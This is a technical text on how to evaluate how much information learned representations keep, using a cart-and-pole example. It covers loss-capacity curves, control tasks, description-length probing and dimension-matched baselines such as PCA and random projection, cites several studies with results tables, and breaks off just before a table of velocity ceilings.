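### Loss-capacity curves

If d is the same for Z and U, two neural networks with the same hidden layers have the same number of parameters on both. The result can still depend on which layers the experimenter chose. In the earlier invented example of an encoder with three frames, the matched comparison suggested a severe loss with linear probes and almost none with small networks.

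Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, proposed measuring how a probe's loss changes with its capacity by plotting a loss-capacity curve. The experimenter picks a family of probes and a list of increasing capacities κ₁ to κ_T, trains the best probe at each capacity, and plots its test loss. Statisticians had long drawn such curves to study models, but Eastwood and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used them to assess representations.

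Their motivating example is predicting the factors that generate an image, such as an object's colour. A linear probe predicts the factors well from a noisy copy of them, but the noise limits the accuracy of any probe. A linear probe does poorly on the raw image, but a large enough probe predicts the factors better from the image than from the noisy copy. A comparison at one capacity could therefore favour either input, depending on the capacity chosen.

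They summarise each curve with two numbers. Informativeness is 1 minus the lowest loss at any capacity. Explicitness measures how little capacity a probe needs to get there:

E = 1 − A / (½ × (κ_T − κ₁) × (ℓ_b − ℓ*))

A is the area between the curve of loss against probe capacity and the curve's own lowest loss, up to the capacity where it reaches that loss. ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline guess, such as the target's mean, and ℓ* is the best possible loss, for example 0. E is 1 if the smallest probe already does as well as any larger one, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ*.

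Explicitness is misleading without informativeness. If a representation contains no information about the target, its ideal curve is flat, the area is zero and the explicitness score E is 1. For example, a single still image doesn't show the pole's velocity, so its representation would get a perfect explicitness score for velocity and about the worst possible informativeness score.

Eastwood and colleagues tested this on MPI3D-Real, about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors, and on Cars3D, about 17,500 rendered images of cars with three. They used three families of probes:

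- Neural networks, from a linear probe up to two hidden layers, each with 512 units per factor. They counted capacity as the parameters beyond those of the linear probe.
- Random Fourier features, which pass the input through fixed random waves and train only a linear readout. Capacity was the number of features, from 16 to 131,072.
- Random forests of 100 decision trees, with a maximum depth from 1 to 32 as the capacity.

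The inputs included raw pixels, the 512 outputs of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and the 10 latents of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. On MPI3D-Real, informativeness and explicitness were:

| Input | Neural network | Random Fourier features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.99, 0.82 | 0.97, 0.44 | 0.96, 0.80 |
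| ImageNet classifier | 0.99, 0.82 | 0.96, 0.58 | 0.89, 0.78 |
| VAE | 0.99, 0.71 | 0.97, 0.69 | 0.93, 0.65 |

The pixels look easier to use than the VAE's latents when the probes are neural networks, but much harder when they are random Fourier features. On Cars3D, which had only 12,600 training images, random Fourier features even reached a higher informativeness from the VAE's latents (0.91) than from the pixels (0.87). The VAE computes its latents from the pixels, so the latents cannot contain more information about the factors. Even the best point on a curve is therefore an estimate of R_F,n for one family of probes and one training set, and it can fall well short of the ceiling.

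They also varied the number of latents in ordinary autoencoders on MPI3D-Real, using neural networks as probes:

| Latents | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Informativeness rises quickly until there are somewhat more latents than factors, which suggests that a very short vector loses information whatever the compression method. This is a reason to give U no more coordinates than Z, since a longer U might hold more information only because it is longer. From 10 latents to 500, informativeness hardly changes, but explicitness rises from 0.72 to 0.93. Eastwood and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to the linear probe at the start of the curve, which has more weights when its input is larger.

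They warn about the same effect when comparing networks. A network's capacity depends on the size of its input, so the curve for raw pixels starts with a far larger linear probe than the curve for ten latents. The depth of a forest or the number of random features is a more natural capacity scale. The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis also affected the scores, though the ranking stayed essentially the same except for raw pixels with network probes. A matched comparison largely avoids this problem, because a network of a given shape has the same number of parameters on both inputs.

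The evidence that explicitness is useful is encouraging but narrow. Across 30 autoencoders and VAEs, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with linear-probe performance on 14 further tasks. Those tasks were weighted sums and thresholds of the same seven factors, so a strong correlation is unsurprising.

For the cart and pole, each curve could start with a linear probe and continue with networks that have two hidden layers of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 units each. At each size, the experimenter would standardise both inputs, tune the learning rate, weight penalty and stopping time separately for Z and U, and repeat the training with several random seeds. If either curve is still improving at 512 units, the experimenter should extend it with larger networks before comparing the lowest losses.

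### Probe size in a pendulum study

*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of its probes without calculating explicitness. Its encoders were trained on videos of a real pendulum. They received two frames of 784 pixels each and learned latents that predict their own near future. Probes then predicted the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle. The figures below give the error in degrees for the best of ten encoder training runs, followed by the mean over all ten.

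| Probe | Trained parameters with 2 latents | Error with 2 latents | Trained parameters with 8 latents | Error with 8 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 random features, linear readout | 258 | 2.05, 15.94 | 258 | 0.23, 0.53 |
| 512 random features, linear readout | 1,026 | 1.62, 15.79 | 1,026 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| One hidden layer of 32 units | 162 | 1.81, 15.85 | 354 | 0.73, 1.58 |
| Two hidden layers of 128 units | 17,154 | 0.28, 13.49 | 17,922 | 0.20, 0.23 |
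| Three hidden layers of 1,024 units | 2,104,322 | 0.23, 13.44 | 2,110,466 | 0.17, 0.21 |

For the best encoder with two latents, a moderate network reduced the error from about 2 degrees to 0.28. A network with more than a hundred times as many parameters reduced it only to 0.23. Martini and colleagues conclude that the latent holds the angle in a curved form that a modest network can decode, and that the large network isn't computing the physics by itself. The small improvement from the extra parameters supports this.

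Parameter count is a poor guide to capacity across probe families. With eight latents, the probe with 128 random features had fewer trained parameters than the network with 32 hidden units, and about a third of its mean error. The count excludes the probe's fixed random weights, which also help compute its predictions.

With two latents, the standard deviation of the error across encoders was about 15 degrees for every probe, while the choice of probe changed the mean by no more than 6 degrees. Some encoders evidently failed to store the angle in a form that even a probe with two million parameters could read. With eight latents, the standard deviation was below 1 degree for every probe. The two-layer networks have nearly the same number of parameters in both settings, so probe size cannot explain the drop in mean error from 13.49 to 0.23 degrees. An experimenter who matched the probes but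 trained only one encoder could easily mistake a bad run for a property of the method.

### Control tasks

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang took another approach to capacity, the control task, in which they gave every word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity has enough capacity to learn arbitrary labels, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about how the representation is organised.

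Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, analyse the method by splitting a probe's average log loss:

loss = H(Y) − I(Y; Z) + KL

H(Y) is the entropy of the target and I(Y; Z) its mutual information with the representation. KL, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. A low loss needs both an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task well. Under log loss, KL is the sum of the unreadable part and the label cost. For a matched comparison, the same equation gives

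loss(Z) − loss(U) = I(Y; U) − I(Y; Z) + KL_Z − KL_U

Matching the probes' capacity is meant to make KL_Z and KL_U cancel. Zhu and Rudzicz show that selectivity, when measured in log loss, relies on a similar cancellation between the real and control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, which randomise the representation instead of the labels, also rely on a similar cancellation. Nobody can verify the cancellation in any of these methods, because the KL terms can't be computed. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, which is false if each word has a fixed control label and the representation identifies the word.

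Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes with more than 10,000 settings and report that the two criteria "highly agree", although the rank correlations between them were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider these correlations high because they are comparable to those between the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are weak, so the choice of criterion can change which probe looks best.

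A control task can still catch false successes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied language models that can be steered towards a correct answer by adding a vector to their hidden states. In 10 of 72 task-model combinations, steering worked although the model's own output layer could not decode the answer from any intermediate state. A two-layer probe, checked with a control task, found the answer in five of the ten. The other five show only that these particular decoders failed. The control also ruled out six apparent successes on an object-colour task, where probes had exceeded 82% top-ten accuracy by exploiting label frequencies.

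A control task for the cart and pole could divide the rail into 50 segments and assign each a random number. The same probe would learn to predict the number for the cart's current segment, once from Z and once from U. If an ordinary probe had already read the cart's position equally well from both, a clear difference on the control task would show that the probe can memorise more easily from one input than from the other. A shuffled-target control breaks the pairing of inputs and targets completely, so on fresh data it serves mainly as a check on the dataset.

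### Curves over the number of labels

A loss-data curve keeps the probe class fixed and varies the number of labels. Eastwood and colleagues credit Whitney and colleagues (2020) with using such curves to judge representations by how many examples a probe needs to reach a low loss. The least-squares formula gives one such curve for each input, and the ranking of two inputs can change with the number of labels. If one input has 32 coordinates and a noise variance of 0.40, and another has 500 coordinates and a noise variance of 0.30, the smaller input gives the lower risk up to about 1,900 labels and the larger one after that.

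When Z and U have equal dimension, the formula multiplies both risks by the same factor at every n, so their curves cannot cross. If the measured curves do cross, something besides dimension must differ, such as the effect of the penalty or the shape of the relationship a network has to learn.

Description-length probing turns a loss-data curve into a single number, and Voita and Titov brought it to the study of language models in 2020. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must send the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Before each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the number of bits needed for the block is the probe's log loss on it. The total number of bits is roughly the area under the curve of loss against the number of labels.

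Suppose 1,000 labels record whether the pole is swinging left or right. Encoding them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. The losses below are invented and are in bits per label.

| Labels in the block | Loss from Z | Loss from U |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Last 600 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 280 | 370 |

Both probes end at the same loss, but the total is 90 bits lower for Z because a probe learns from it with fewer labels. This difference matters if labels will be scarce, but it doesn't mean that U contains less information. The individual curves are more helpful here than the total because they show whether the losses converge.

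Capacity and label count also interact, since a large network may do worse than a small one with 1,000 labels and better with 100,000. Eastwood and colleagues found that larger training sets narrowed the gaps between small and large representations. A coarse grid of three or four probe sizes at three or four label counts, run on both inputs, is therefore a sensible minimum.

### Strong probes and failed training

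The objection that a strong probe may learn the task by itself is most serious at the high-capacity end of these curves. Even if a latent stored only a compressed copy of three camera frames, a large enough probe could learn to compute the pole's velocity from it. Its high score would then be weak evidence that the encoder had extracted the velocity.

This is a good objection to claims about what a latent makes easy to use, but it is much weaker against claims about lost information. On fresh data from unseen episodes, no probe can consistently predict a target from a latent that holds nothing about it, and the compressed frames do contain the velocity. In a matched comparison, U gets the same strong probe. As the probes approach the best performance their inputs allow, the gap between them approaches R*(Z) − R*(U), while a gap between weak probes may mostly reflect how the two inputs are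 arranged. Results from both ends of the curve are therefore needed because they answer different questions.

A more practical risk is that a large probe trains badly. In another experiment, Lee, Suh and Lee trained networks to pick out, from 33 candidates, the action a robot had taken in Cube, a task where an arm moves a block. The other candidates came from a learned model of the robot's behaviour. Networks given only the candidates chose correctly 36.7% of the time. Networks that also received a history of three latents and two earlier actions chose correctly 35.8% of the time, and their log loss was also slightly worse, at 2.275 compared with 2.228.

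Extra input cannot raise the lowest achievable risk, and a network can ignore the history by setting the relevant weights to zero. In the four-part sum, the drop therefore falls under R_F,n − R_F, which includes optimisation failures as well as the error due to limited labels. Lee, Suh and Lee attribute the drop to optimisation with finite capacity. A longer training run with one seed narrowed the gap but did not close it. The difference is small, and standard errors in these measurements ran up to 0.031, so some of it may be noise. Still, the history should have helped, since the loss fell to 2.076 when the networks received the physical state history instead of the latents. On a second task, the latent history raised accuracy from 29.6% to 41.5%.

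When one input contains the other, as here, the training loss helps identify the cause. If the larger probe has a higher training loss than the smaller one, optimisation has failed, because a solution at least as good was available. The experimenter can start the larger probe at that solution by copying the smaller probe's trained weights and setting the weights on the new inputs to zero. If the larger probe has a lower training loss but a higher test loss, it has overfitted, and more labels or a stronger penalty may help. Neither Z nor U contains the other, so this test can't compare them directly, but the experimenter can run it on each by adding coordinates a few at a time.

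## Reducing the observation to the latent's size

A matched comparison needs a reduced observation U with as many coordinates as the latent. Whatever produces U is itself an encoder, because it turns 12,288 numbers into 32, and it loses information of its own. In terms of the best achievable risks,

R*(Z) − R*(U) = (R*(Z) − R*(X)) − (R*(U) − R*(X))

The first bracket is the encoder's loss, which the experimenter wants to measure, and the second is the reduction's loss. If the reduction loses more than the encoder does, the difference is negative and the encoder seems to have lost nothing.

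Every reduction has this problem. Even a lossless one could produce numbers that no ordinary probe can read, and any practical one drops something. A high score on U is therefore more informative than a low one. If a probe scores clearly higher on U than on Z, the observation must have held information about the target, and d numbers can carry it in a form that this class of probe can read. If the probe scores no higher on U, the encoder may have kept everything, or the reduction may have dropped as much as the encoder did.

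### An example with ten coordinates

Suppose an observation has ten independent Gaussian coordinates. The first nine, x₁ to x₉, are nuisance variables, each with variance 4 and independent of the target. The tenth is x₁₀ = y + e, where the target y has variance 1 and the noise e has variance 0.25. The best predictor is a multiple of x₁₀, and it explains 1/1.25 of the target's variance, so the ceiling on R² is 0.8.

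An encoder compresses this observation to three coordinates:

Z = (x₁₀ + 0.559x₁, x₂, x₃)

The first coordinate has variance 1.25 + 0.559² × 4 = 2.5, so the best R² from the latent is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The encoder mixed nuisance into the useful coordinate and so lost half of the explainable variance. The table compares this latent with five reductions to three coordinates, assuming ample labels.

| Reduction | R² from U | Question that the comparison with Z answers |
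|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.00 | Does the latent hold more about the target than the linear summary that best reconstructs the observation? |
| Random projection | 0.11 on average | Does it hold more than arbitrary linear mixtures of the observation? |
| Supervised linear reduction | 0.80 | Does it hold as much as the best linear summary for this target? |
| Untrained copy of the encoder | 0.11 on average, if the encoder is linear | Has training made the target easier or harder to read? |
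| Same architecture trained on the target | 0.80 if training succeeds | Could this architecture have kept the target in so few numbers? |

The latent's 0.40 beats the first two reductions easily. An experimenter who ran only those would conclude that the encoder had done well.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each coordinate's mean, computes the covariance matrix of the training observations, and finds its eigenvectors. It then projects each observation onto the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions of greatest variance. Of all linear reductions to d coordinates, PCA allows the most accurate linear reconstruction of the observation. It needs no labels and gives the same result on every run, unless eigenvalues are tied.

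PCA fails when the target depends on low-variance directions. In the example, the covariance matrix has nine eigenvalues of 4 and one of 1.25, so the three components PCA keeps are all nuisance and the score is exactly 0.

PCA is particularly likely to discard velocity. Suppose a pixel has the same variance v in two successive frames, with a correlation of 0.98 between them. The normalised sum of the two values has variance 1.98v, and the normalised difference has variance 0.02v. Most of the evidence about motion is in the differences, and PCA on stacked frames ranks them last. The experimenter could instead give PCA the newest frame and magnified frame differences, but the amount of magnification would then largely determine what PCA keeps.

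Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found a similar problem in photographs. They projected the images of TinyImagenet, a classification dataset, onto either the top or the bottom principal directions and trained a classifier on each version. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy with the top directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explained only 20%.

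A few directions hold most of the variance in images, so the bottom set must have had many more dimensions than the top one. The experiment therefore shows that the high-variance directions miss much of what a classifier needs, but not that a low-variance direction is more useful than a high-variance one.

Balestriero and LeCun also derived a measure, for linear models, of how well the top k components serve a classification task. On images without backgrounds, the components served classification well even with k at 20% of the input dimension. On TinyImagenet, the measure rose linearly with k and reached its maximum only with all the components. TinyImagenet's images have 64 × 64 × 3 numbers, as the cart and pole images do, so 32 components would get about 0.3% of the way to that maximum. The components were also less useful for finer classes. A plain rendered scene such as the cart and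 pole is probably closer to the images without backgrounds, at least for positions and angles.

A tie with PCA can also mislead when the encoder learned by reconstructing its input. Balestriero and LeCun found that deep autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the others much more slowly. Such an encoder may drop the same low-variance information as PCA, and then both probes would fail.

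Useful quantities can account for a large share of the variance in a learned latent, even though they often don't in pixels. *State of Mind* (2026) studied a model of brain activity whose latent has 2,048 coordinates. Linear probes on the top 12 principal components of its predicted latents recovered half of the full score on two benchmarks, and 48 components recovered 80%. On one benchmark, the top 32 components scored 4.0%, compared with 1.5% for 32 random dimensions. PCA may therefore be a good way to shorten a latent even if it is a poor way to shorten the observation that the latent encodes.

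PCA can also work well on raw inputs, as a benchmark for gene clusters shows. These clusters are groups of neighbouring genes that together produce a natural chemical. Xiao, Takano and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal*, compared twelve ways of representing them, each using between 256 and 8,000 numbers. As a check, they reduced the nine largest representations to 256 principal components and repeated the evaluation.

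One of the nine has no trained encoder and counts how often each of 3,932 types of protein domain occurs in a cluster. Linear probes on these counts predicted 13 properties of the cluster's product with an average rank correlation of 0.354, the second lowest of the twelve. After PCA cut the counts to 256 components, the correlation rose to 0.622, the highest of all. PCA added no information, so the original score must have reflected the difficulty of fitting so many inputs when the underlying database holds only about three thousand characterised clusters. Without the cut, the experimenters could easily have credited the trained encoders with an advantage that came mostly from the smaller size of their latents.

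The same check produced a false loss for two other representations, which count short sequences of amino acids or of DNA letters. Xiao and colleagues used them to find a cluster's product among many molecules and recorded how often the right one was in the top ten. After the cut, this rate fell from 0.549 to 0.103 for the amino-acid counts and from 0.299 to 0.052 for the DNA counts. When the researchers rescaled each shortened vector to length 1, the uncertainty intervals overlapped those of the full versions. The retrieval model had previously received the components without rescaling, so most of the apparent loss came from scale. Standardising or whitening U by the same rule as Z prevents this kind of error.

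*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) also used PCA to control for dimension. It reversed the usual probe by predicting a model's hidden states from blocks of known features, such as acoustic measurements and word vectors. It measured a block's contribution by how much the unexplained variance rose when that block was removed. The word block had 100 dimensions and the acoustic block 25, which made a direct comparison unfair. In a speech model, the word block kept about 57% of its contribution when cut to 25 principal components, and about 29% when cut to 10.

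Shen and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the block's measured contribution reflects its dimension. But PCA removes information about words along with the coordinates, so this test alone can't separate the effect of dimension from the effect of lost information. For other blocks, they also shuffled the block's rows across examples, which kept the dimension fixed. The results closely matched those from removing the block, so the number of inputs alone seems to have mattered little. This agrees with the least-squares formula, by which 100 extra coordinates would raise the error by only 0.05% with about 184,000 independent training examples. The fall to 57% most likely comes from the information PCA discarded.

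### Random projection

A random projection multiplies the observation by a matrix with d rows, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The experimenter draws the matrix once and uses it for every training and test observation. The method requires no fitting and no labels, so it can't overfit.

People often justify random projection with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For N points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the lemma guarantees a linear map to d dimensions that changes the squared distance between any two of the points by at most a fraction ε, provided that

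d ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the original observation, which makes it attractive for images, but it requires many dimensions. For 10,000 images, d must be about 7,900 at a tolerance of 10%, and 443 even at 50%. With 32 dimensions, this form of the lemma covers no more than three points at any tolerance. The bound is conservative, and a projection to 32 dimensions often roughly preserves distances, but the lemma doesn't guarantee this.

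A map can also roughly preserve distances and still lose the target. In the ten-coordinate example, the useful coordinate contributes 1.25 of the total variance of 37.25, so deleting it would change squared distances by only 3.4% on average. The lemma treats all contributions to distance alike, so it doesn't guarantee that a small difference will survive, even if that difference determines the target.

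The score in the example follows from geometry. If all ten coordinates had equal variance, three random directions would capture 3/10 of the useful one on average, for an R² of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Whitening the observation before the projection makes the variances equal. Without whitening, the stronger nuisance coordinates mask much of the useful one, and the average R² falls to 0.11. For an image whose target depends on a single direction among 12,288 with equal variance, a linear probe on 32 random directions would reach only 0.26% of the ceiling on average.

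The comparison with a random projection depends heavily on the probe class, because a stronger probe may recover much more from the projection. Still images of the cart and pole vary only with position and angle. If they vary smoothly, almost any linear map to five or more coordinates will keep different images distinct. A large network trained on many labels could then recover position and angle, although a linear probe on the same projection might recover little.

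Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used a random projection as a control for probes on language models. The probes predicted properties such as whether a person in a short story had acted intentionally or had foreseen the outcome. For the control, the researchers projected each layer's hidden states to 64 random dimensions and trained the same type of linear classifier on the result. The original probes generally did better than this control and consistently did better than probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance.

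Yu and colleagues point out that the random projection is a compressed representation, not a chance baseline, because it still contains part of the hidden state. A probe that only ties with it may therefore be reading real information. A probe that beats it may benefit from more inputs as well as from the information the projection dropped. Their control compresses the latent, whereas a matched comparison compresses the observation to the latent's size so that both probes get the same number of inputs.

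### Supervised linear reduction

Unlike the two reductions so far, partial least squares uses the target. Its first component is the projection onto the unit-length direction that gives the greatest covariance with the target. The method then subtracts from every coordinate the part that this component predicts, finds the next direction in what remains, and repeats until it has d components. In the example, only x₁₀ covaries with the target, so the first component is x₁₀ and scores 0.8.

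Partial least squares can need several components where ordinary regression needs one. Suppose a sensor delivers x₁₀ + 0.559x₁ instead of x₁₀, while x₁ remains available as a separate coordinate. Because x₁ has no covariance with the target, the first component is the contaminated coordinate, which scores 0.4. The second component adds x₁, so the probe can subtract the contamination, as ordinary regression would immediately, and the score returns to 0.8.

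Reduced-rank regression is useful when there are several targets. The experimenter fits all of them by least squares, applies PCA to the fitted values, and keeps the d strongest components. If there are fewer than d targets, keeping d components removes nothing. The cart and pole have four state variables (two positions and two velocities), so the method yields only four useful coordinates out of 32. For a single target, it yields one, which is the ordinary least-squares prediction.

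PCA and least-squares regression are limiting cases of a linear reduction analysed by Balestriero and LeCun, which minimises the error in predicting the labels plus λ times the error in reconstructing the input. The solution becomes regression as λ approaches 0 and PCA as λ grows without limit.

In the ten-coordinate example, including x₁₀ among the three components lowers the prediction error by 0.8 and the reconstruction error by 1.25. Including a nuisance coordinate lowers only the reconstruction error, by 4. The reduction therefore keeps x₁₀ when 0.8 + 1.25λ > 4λ, or when λ is below about 0.29. U's score drops from 0.8 to 0 when λ rises above that value. An intermediate λ is helpful when the experimenter wants U to describe the whole observation but also hold the target.

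The weakness of supervised reduction is that it needs labels. A regression-based U has a weight for every coordinate of the observation, and all of these weights have to be fit from the labels. This brings back most of the imbalance of a full-size probe on the observation.

The least-squares formula shows how this can reverse a result. In the example, the regression direction uses ten coordinates and leaves a noise variance of 0.2, while the latent uses three and leaves 0.6.

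| Labels | R² from regression-based U | R² from Z |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

With 13 labels, the better reduction looks worse than a constant guess. A simulator can usually supply enough labels to avoid this. Where labels are scarce, the experimenter can first reduce the image to a few hundred principal components and apply the supervised step to those, though PCA may already have discarded the information about the target.

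The experimenter should also fit the supervised reduction and the probe on different labelled examples. Otherwise, if the reduction has overfitted its training labels, the probe will give too much weight to a coordinate that is mostly noise.

### An untrained copy of the encoder

An untrained copy has the encoder's architecture but random starting weights. The experimenter freezes it, passes the same observations through it, and trains the usual probe on its d outputs. Unlike PCA, the copy processes the image with the same convolutions, frame stacking and output normalisation as the trained encoder. If the architecture by itself makes a quantity easy to read, the untrained copy will have that advantage too.

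The comparison measures the effect of training. A clearly higher score for the trained encoder means training made the target easier to read, while a lower score means training removed the target or entangled it. Badger's decoder did almost equally badly on an untrained transformer and on one trained to predict the next token, so training had added almost nothing that this decoder could use. An encoder can score much higher than its untrained copy and still have lost information. In the example, an untrained linear encoder is just a random projection, and the lossy latent beats it by a wide margin.

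Xiao and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, which assigns a random vector of 256 numbers to each type of protein domain and pools the vectors over a gene cluster. Apart from normalisation, this is a random projection of the domain counts. The table compares it with the 256-component PCA of those counts and with two trained encoders that also output 256 numbers. All scores are for test clusters chosen at random.

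| Representation (256 numbers) | Product properties (rank correlation) | Right molecule in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.523 | 0.542 |
| PCA of domain counts | 0.622 | 0.596 |
| DeepBGC (trained) | 0.591 | 0.440 |
| BiGCARP (trained) | 0.574 | 0.559 |

DeepBGC predicted properties better than the random vectors did but was worse at retrieving the right molecule. Training therefore seems to have made information about properties easier to use and information that identifies the molecule harder to use. The uncertainty on each retrieval score is large (about ±0.07 to 0.08), but DeepBGC also scored below the random vectors on the three other retrieval tests.

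This table is close to a matched comparison, because all four representations have the same dimension and the same kind of readout. PCA of the counts matches or beats the trained encoders on both tasks, even though the encoders received the order of the domains as well as the counts. Their lower scores suggest that they dropped or obscured something the counts contain, though PCA's small lead in property prediction may be due to chance. PCA also did better than the random projection here, unlike in the ten-coordinate example, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the dataset.

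### An encoder trained on the target

The last baseline has the same architecture and output size as the encoder under test and receives the same frames, but it is trained to predict the target. The experimenter adds a small prediction layer to the network's d outputs, trains both together on labelled observations, then discards the added layer and freezes the rest. The experimenter then trains a new probe on other labelled examples to predict the target from the frozen network's outputs.

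A high score shows that the architecture can extract the target and store it in d numbers. If the original latent scores low with the same probes, its size and architecture can't be the reason. The remaining explanations are the training objective, the training data and the optimisation. A low score for the reduced observation is much weaker evidence, since a network with millions of weights may overfit or train badly.

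This baseline can also be unfair to the original encoder because it may devote all 32 coordinates to the pole's velocity, while a world model must keep the cart's position, the pole's angle and whatever else it has to predict. A fairer version keeps the original training objective and adds a term for the target.

Balestriero and LeCun ran an experiment of this type with autoencoders on images from ten ImageNet classes. They trained pairs of networks with identical settings, except that one in each pair also had a linear classifier on its latent. The two had practically the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, yet at a given reconstruction error, classification accuracy varied from 50% to almost 90%. The network trained with the classifier also did better when the images were classified with a non-linear probe on the latent.

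The result is strong evidence that the plain autoencoders could have kept the classes in a readable form while reconstructing almost as well. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an encoder has kept a particular target. Balestriero and LeCun note that good reconstruction and readable classes can coexist when the latent is large enough. With a very short latent, adding the target may force out other information, so the experimenter should report the original training loss for both encoders along with the probe scores.

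### Running the comparison

The experimenter should fit every reduction on training data only. This includes PCA, which uses no labels but whose means, scales and eigenvectors can still reflect features of the test episodes if it is fitted on them. Xiao and colleagues refitted PCA for each cross-validation fold, using only that fold's training rows. For video, each fold should consist of whole episodes.

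U must come from the same frames as Z. If the encoder receives three frames of the cart and pole, the reduction starts from 3 × 12,288 = 36,864 numbers, plus any past actions the encoder receives. The probe can widen this window further by taking several latents. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave one of their probes three consecutive latents from LeWorldModel, each with 192 coordinates, for a total of 576 inputs. A matched U would also need 576 numbers, computed from every frame that contributed to the three latents.

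Random projections and untrained copies need several draws, because scores vary from one draw to the next. In the ten-coordinate example, the standard deviation of R² between draws is 0.09. About a tenth of draws score below 0.02, and another tenth score above 0.23. Averaging 20 draws reduces the standard error to 0.02. The spread between draws is worth reporting too, since it shows how far a single draw could be from the average. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) drew a new random basis for each seed when it tested how many latent directions a planner needs.

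That study also varied the number of directions. On most tasks, planning worked about as well with a random basis as with directions chosen for their information. But a linear probe needed far fewer of the chosen directions than random ones to recover the true state. Comparing only planning success would have missed most of that difference.

For the ten-coordinate observation, varying d gives these scores, with random projections averaged over many draws:

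| Coordinates in U | PCA | Random projection | Regression direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the row with three coordinates matches the latent's size, but the other rows help explain its result. The PCA score rises suddenly at the last component, which shows that the target lies in the direction of least variance. The random projection's score rises steadily, which shows that the information is present all along and that the projection dilutes it. If the PCA score had stayed at 0.05 from one coordinate to ten, the observation would probably contain little that this probe can use.

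If the experimenter runs several reductions, the one with the highest score gives the strictest test of the encoder. The experimenter should choose it on validation episodes, as with the ridge penalty. In the example, the experimenter would choose the regression direction if labels were plentiful, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.40 would show that the encoder lost information.

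## Testing whether the observation holds the information

If probes fail on the latent and on every reduced observation, the observation may lack information about the target, or the encoder and the reductions may all have dropped it. The experimenter has to test the full observation to find out which. A predictor that beats the best constant guess on fresh data proves that the observation holds information about the target. The observation may still hold such information if every predictor tried fails.

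This asymmetry follows from the definition of R*(X), the lowest risk that any function of the observation can reach. Every predictor's risk on fresh data is an upper limit on R*(X). If some predictor explains 30% of the target's variance, the best possible function of the observation explains at least 30%, whatever the predictor's size. A predictor that explains nothing shows only that R*(X) is no higher than the target's variance, which the experimenter already knew.

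*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes networks that read 16 pairs of symbols and then had to name the partner of a given symbol, so the answer was always in the input. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, was right 0.5% of the time, about the rate of guessing among 256 symbols. A transformer with a similar number of parameters was right every time. An experimenter who had tried only LSTMs could easily have concluded that the input lacked the answer.

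The experimenter also has to rule out luck. Suppose a network predicts which way the pole is swinging from one image per test episode and is right in 120 of 200 episodes. Guessing would do that well about 0.3% of the time. But if the experimenter tries 20 networks on those episodes and reports the best, the chance that at least one does that well by guessing is about 5%. This is another reason to choose among networks using validation episodes.

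### Full-size predictors and extra frames

The most direct way to test whether the observation holds the information is to train a large network end to end to predict the target from the full observation, without compressing the image to 32 numbers. Capacity matching doesn't matter here, because the aim is to find the lowest possible upper bound on R*(X). The experimenter can use the best available architecture, pretrained weights and as many labels as the simulator can supply.

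The same network should also be trained to predict something the image certainly shows, such as the cart's position. If it fails on that too, its failure on velocity doesn't indicate whether the image contains velocity information. If it predicts position well and velocity not at all, it becomes more likely that the image lacks that information, though the result could be the same if velocity were present but harder to compute.

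Adding frames changes the observation itself. For a velocity, extra frames should lower R*(X) a great deal. Suppose that one frame gives the pole's angle with a standard error of 0.5 degrees, that frames arrive every 0.02 seconds, and that the velocity is constant over the window. The standard error of a straight-line fit through k frames is then

0.5 / (0.02 × √S), where S = Σ(i − mean of i)² over i = 1 to k

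If velocities are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 degrees per second and are independent of the angle, the ceilings are:

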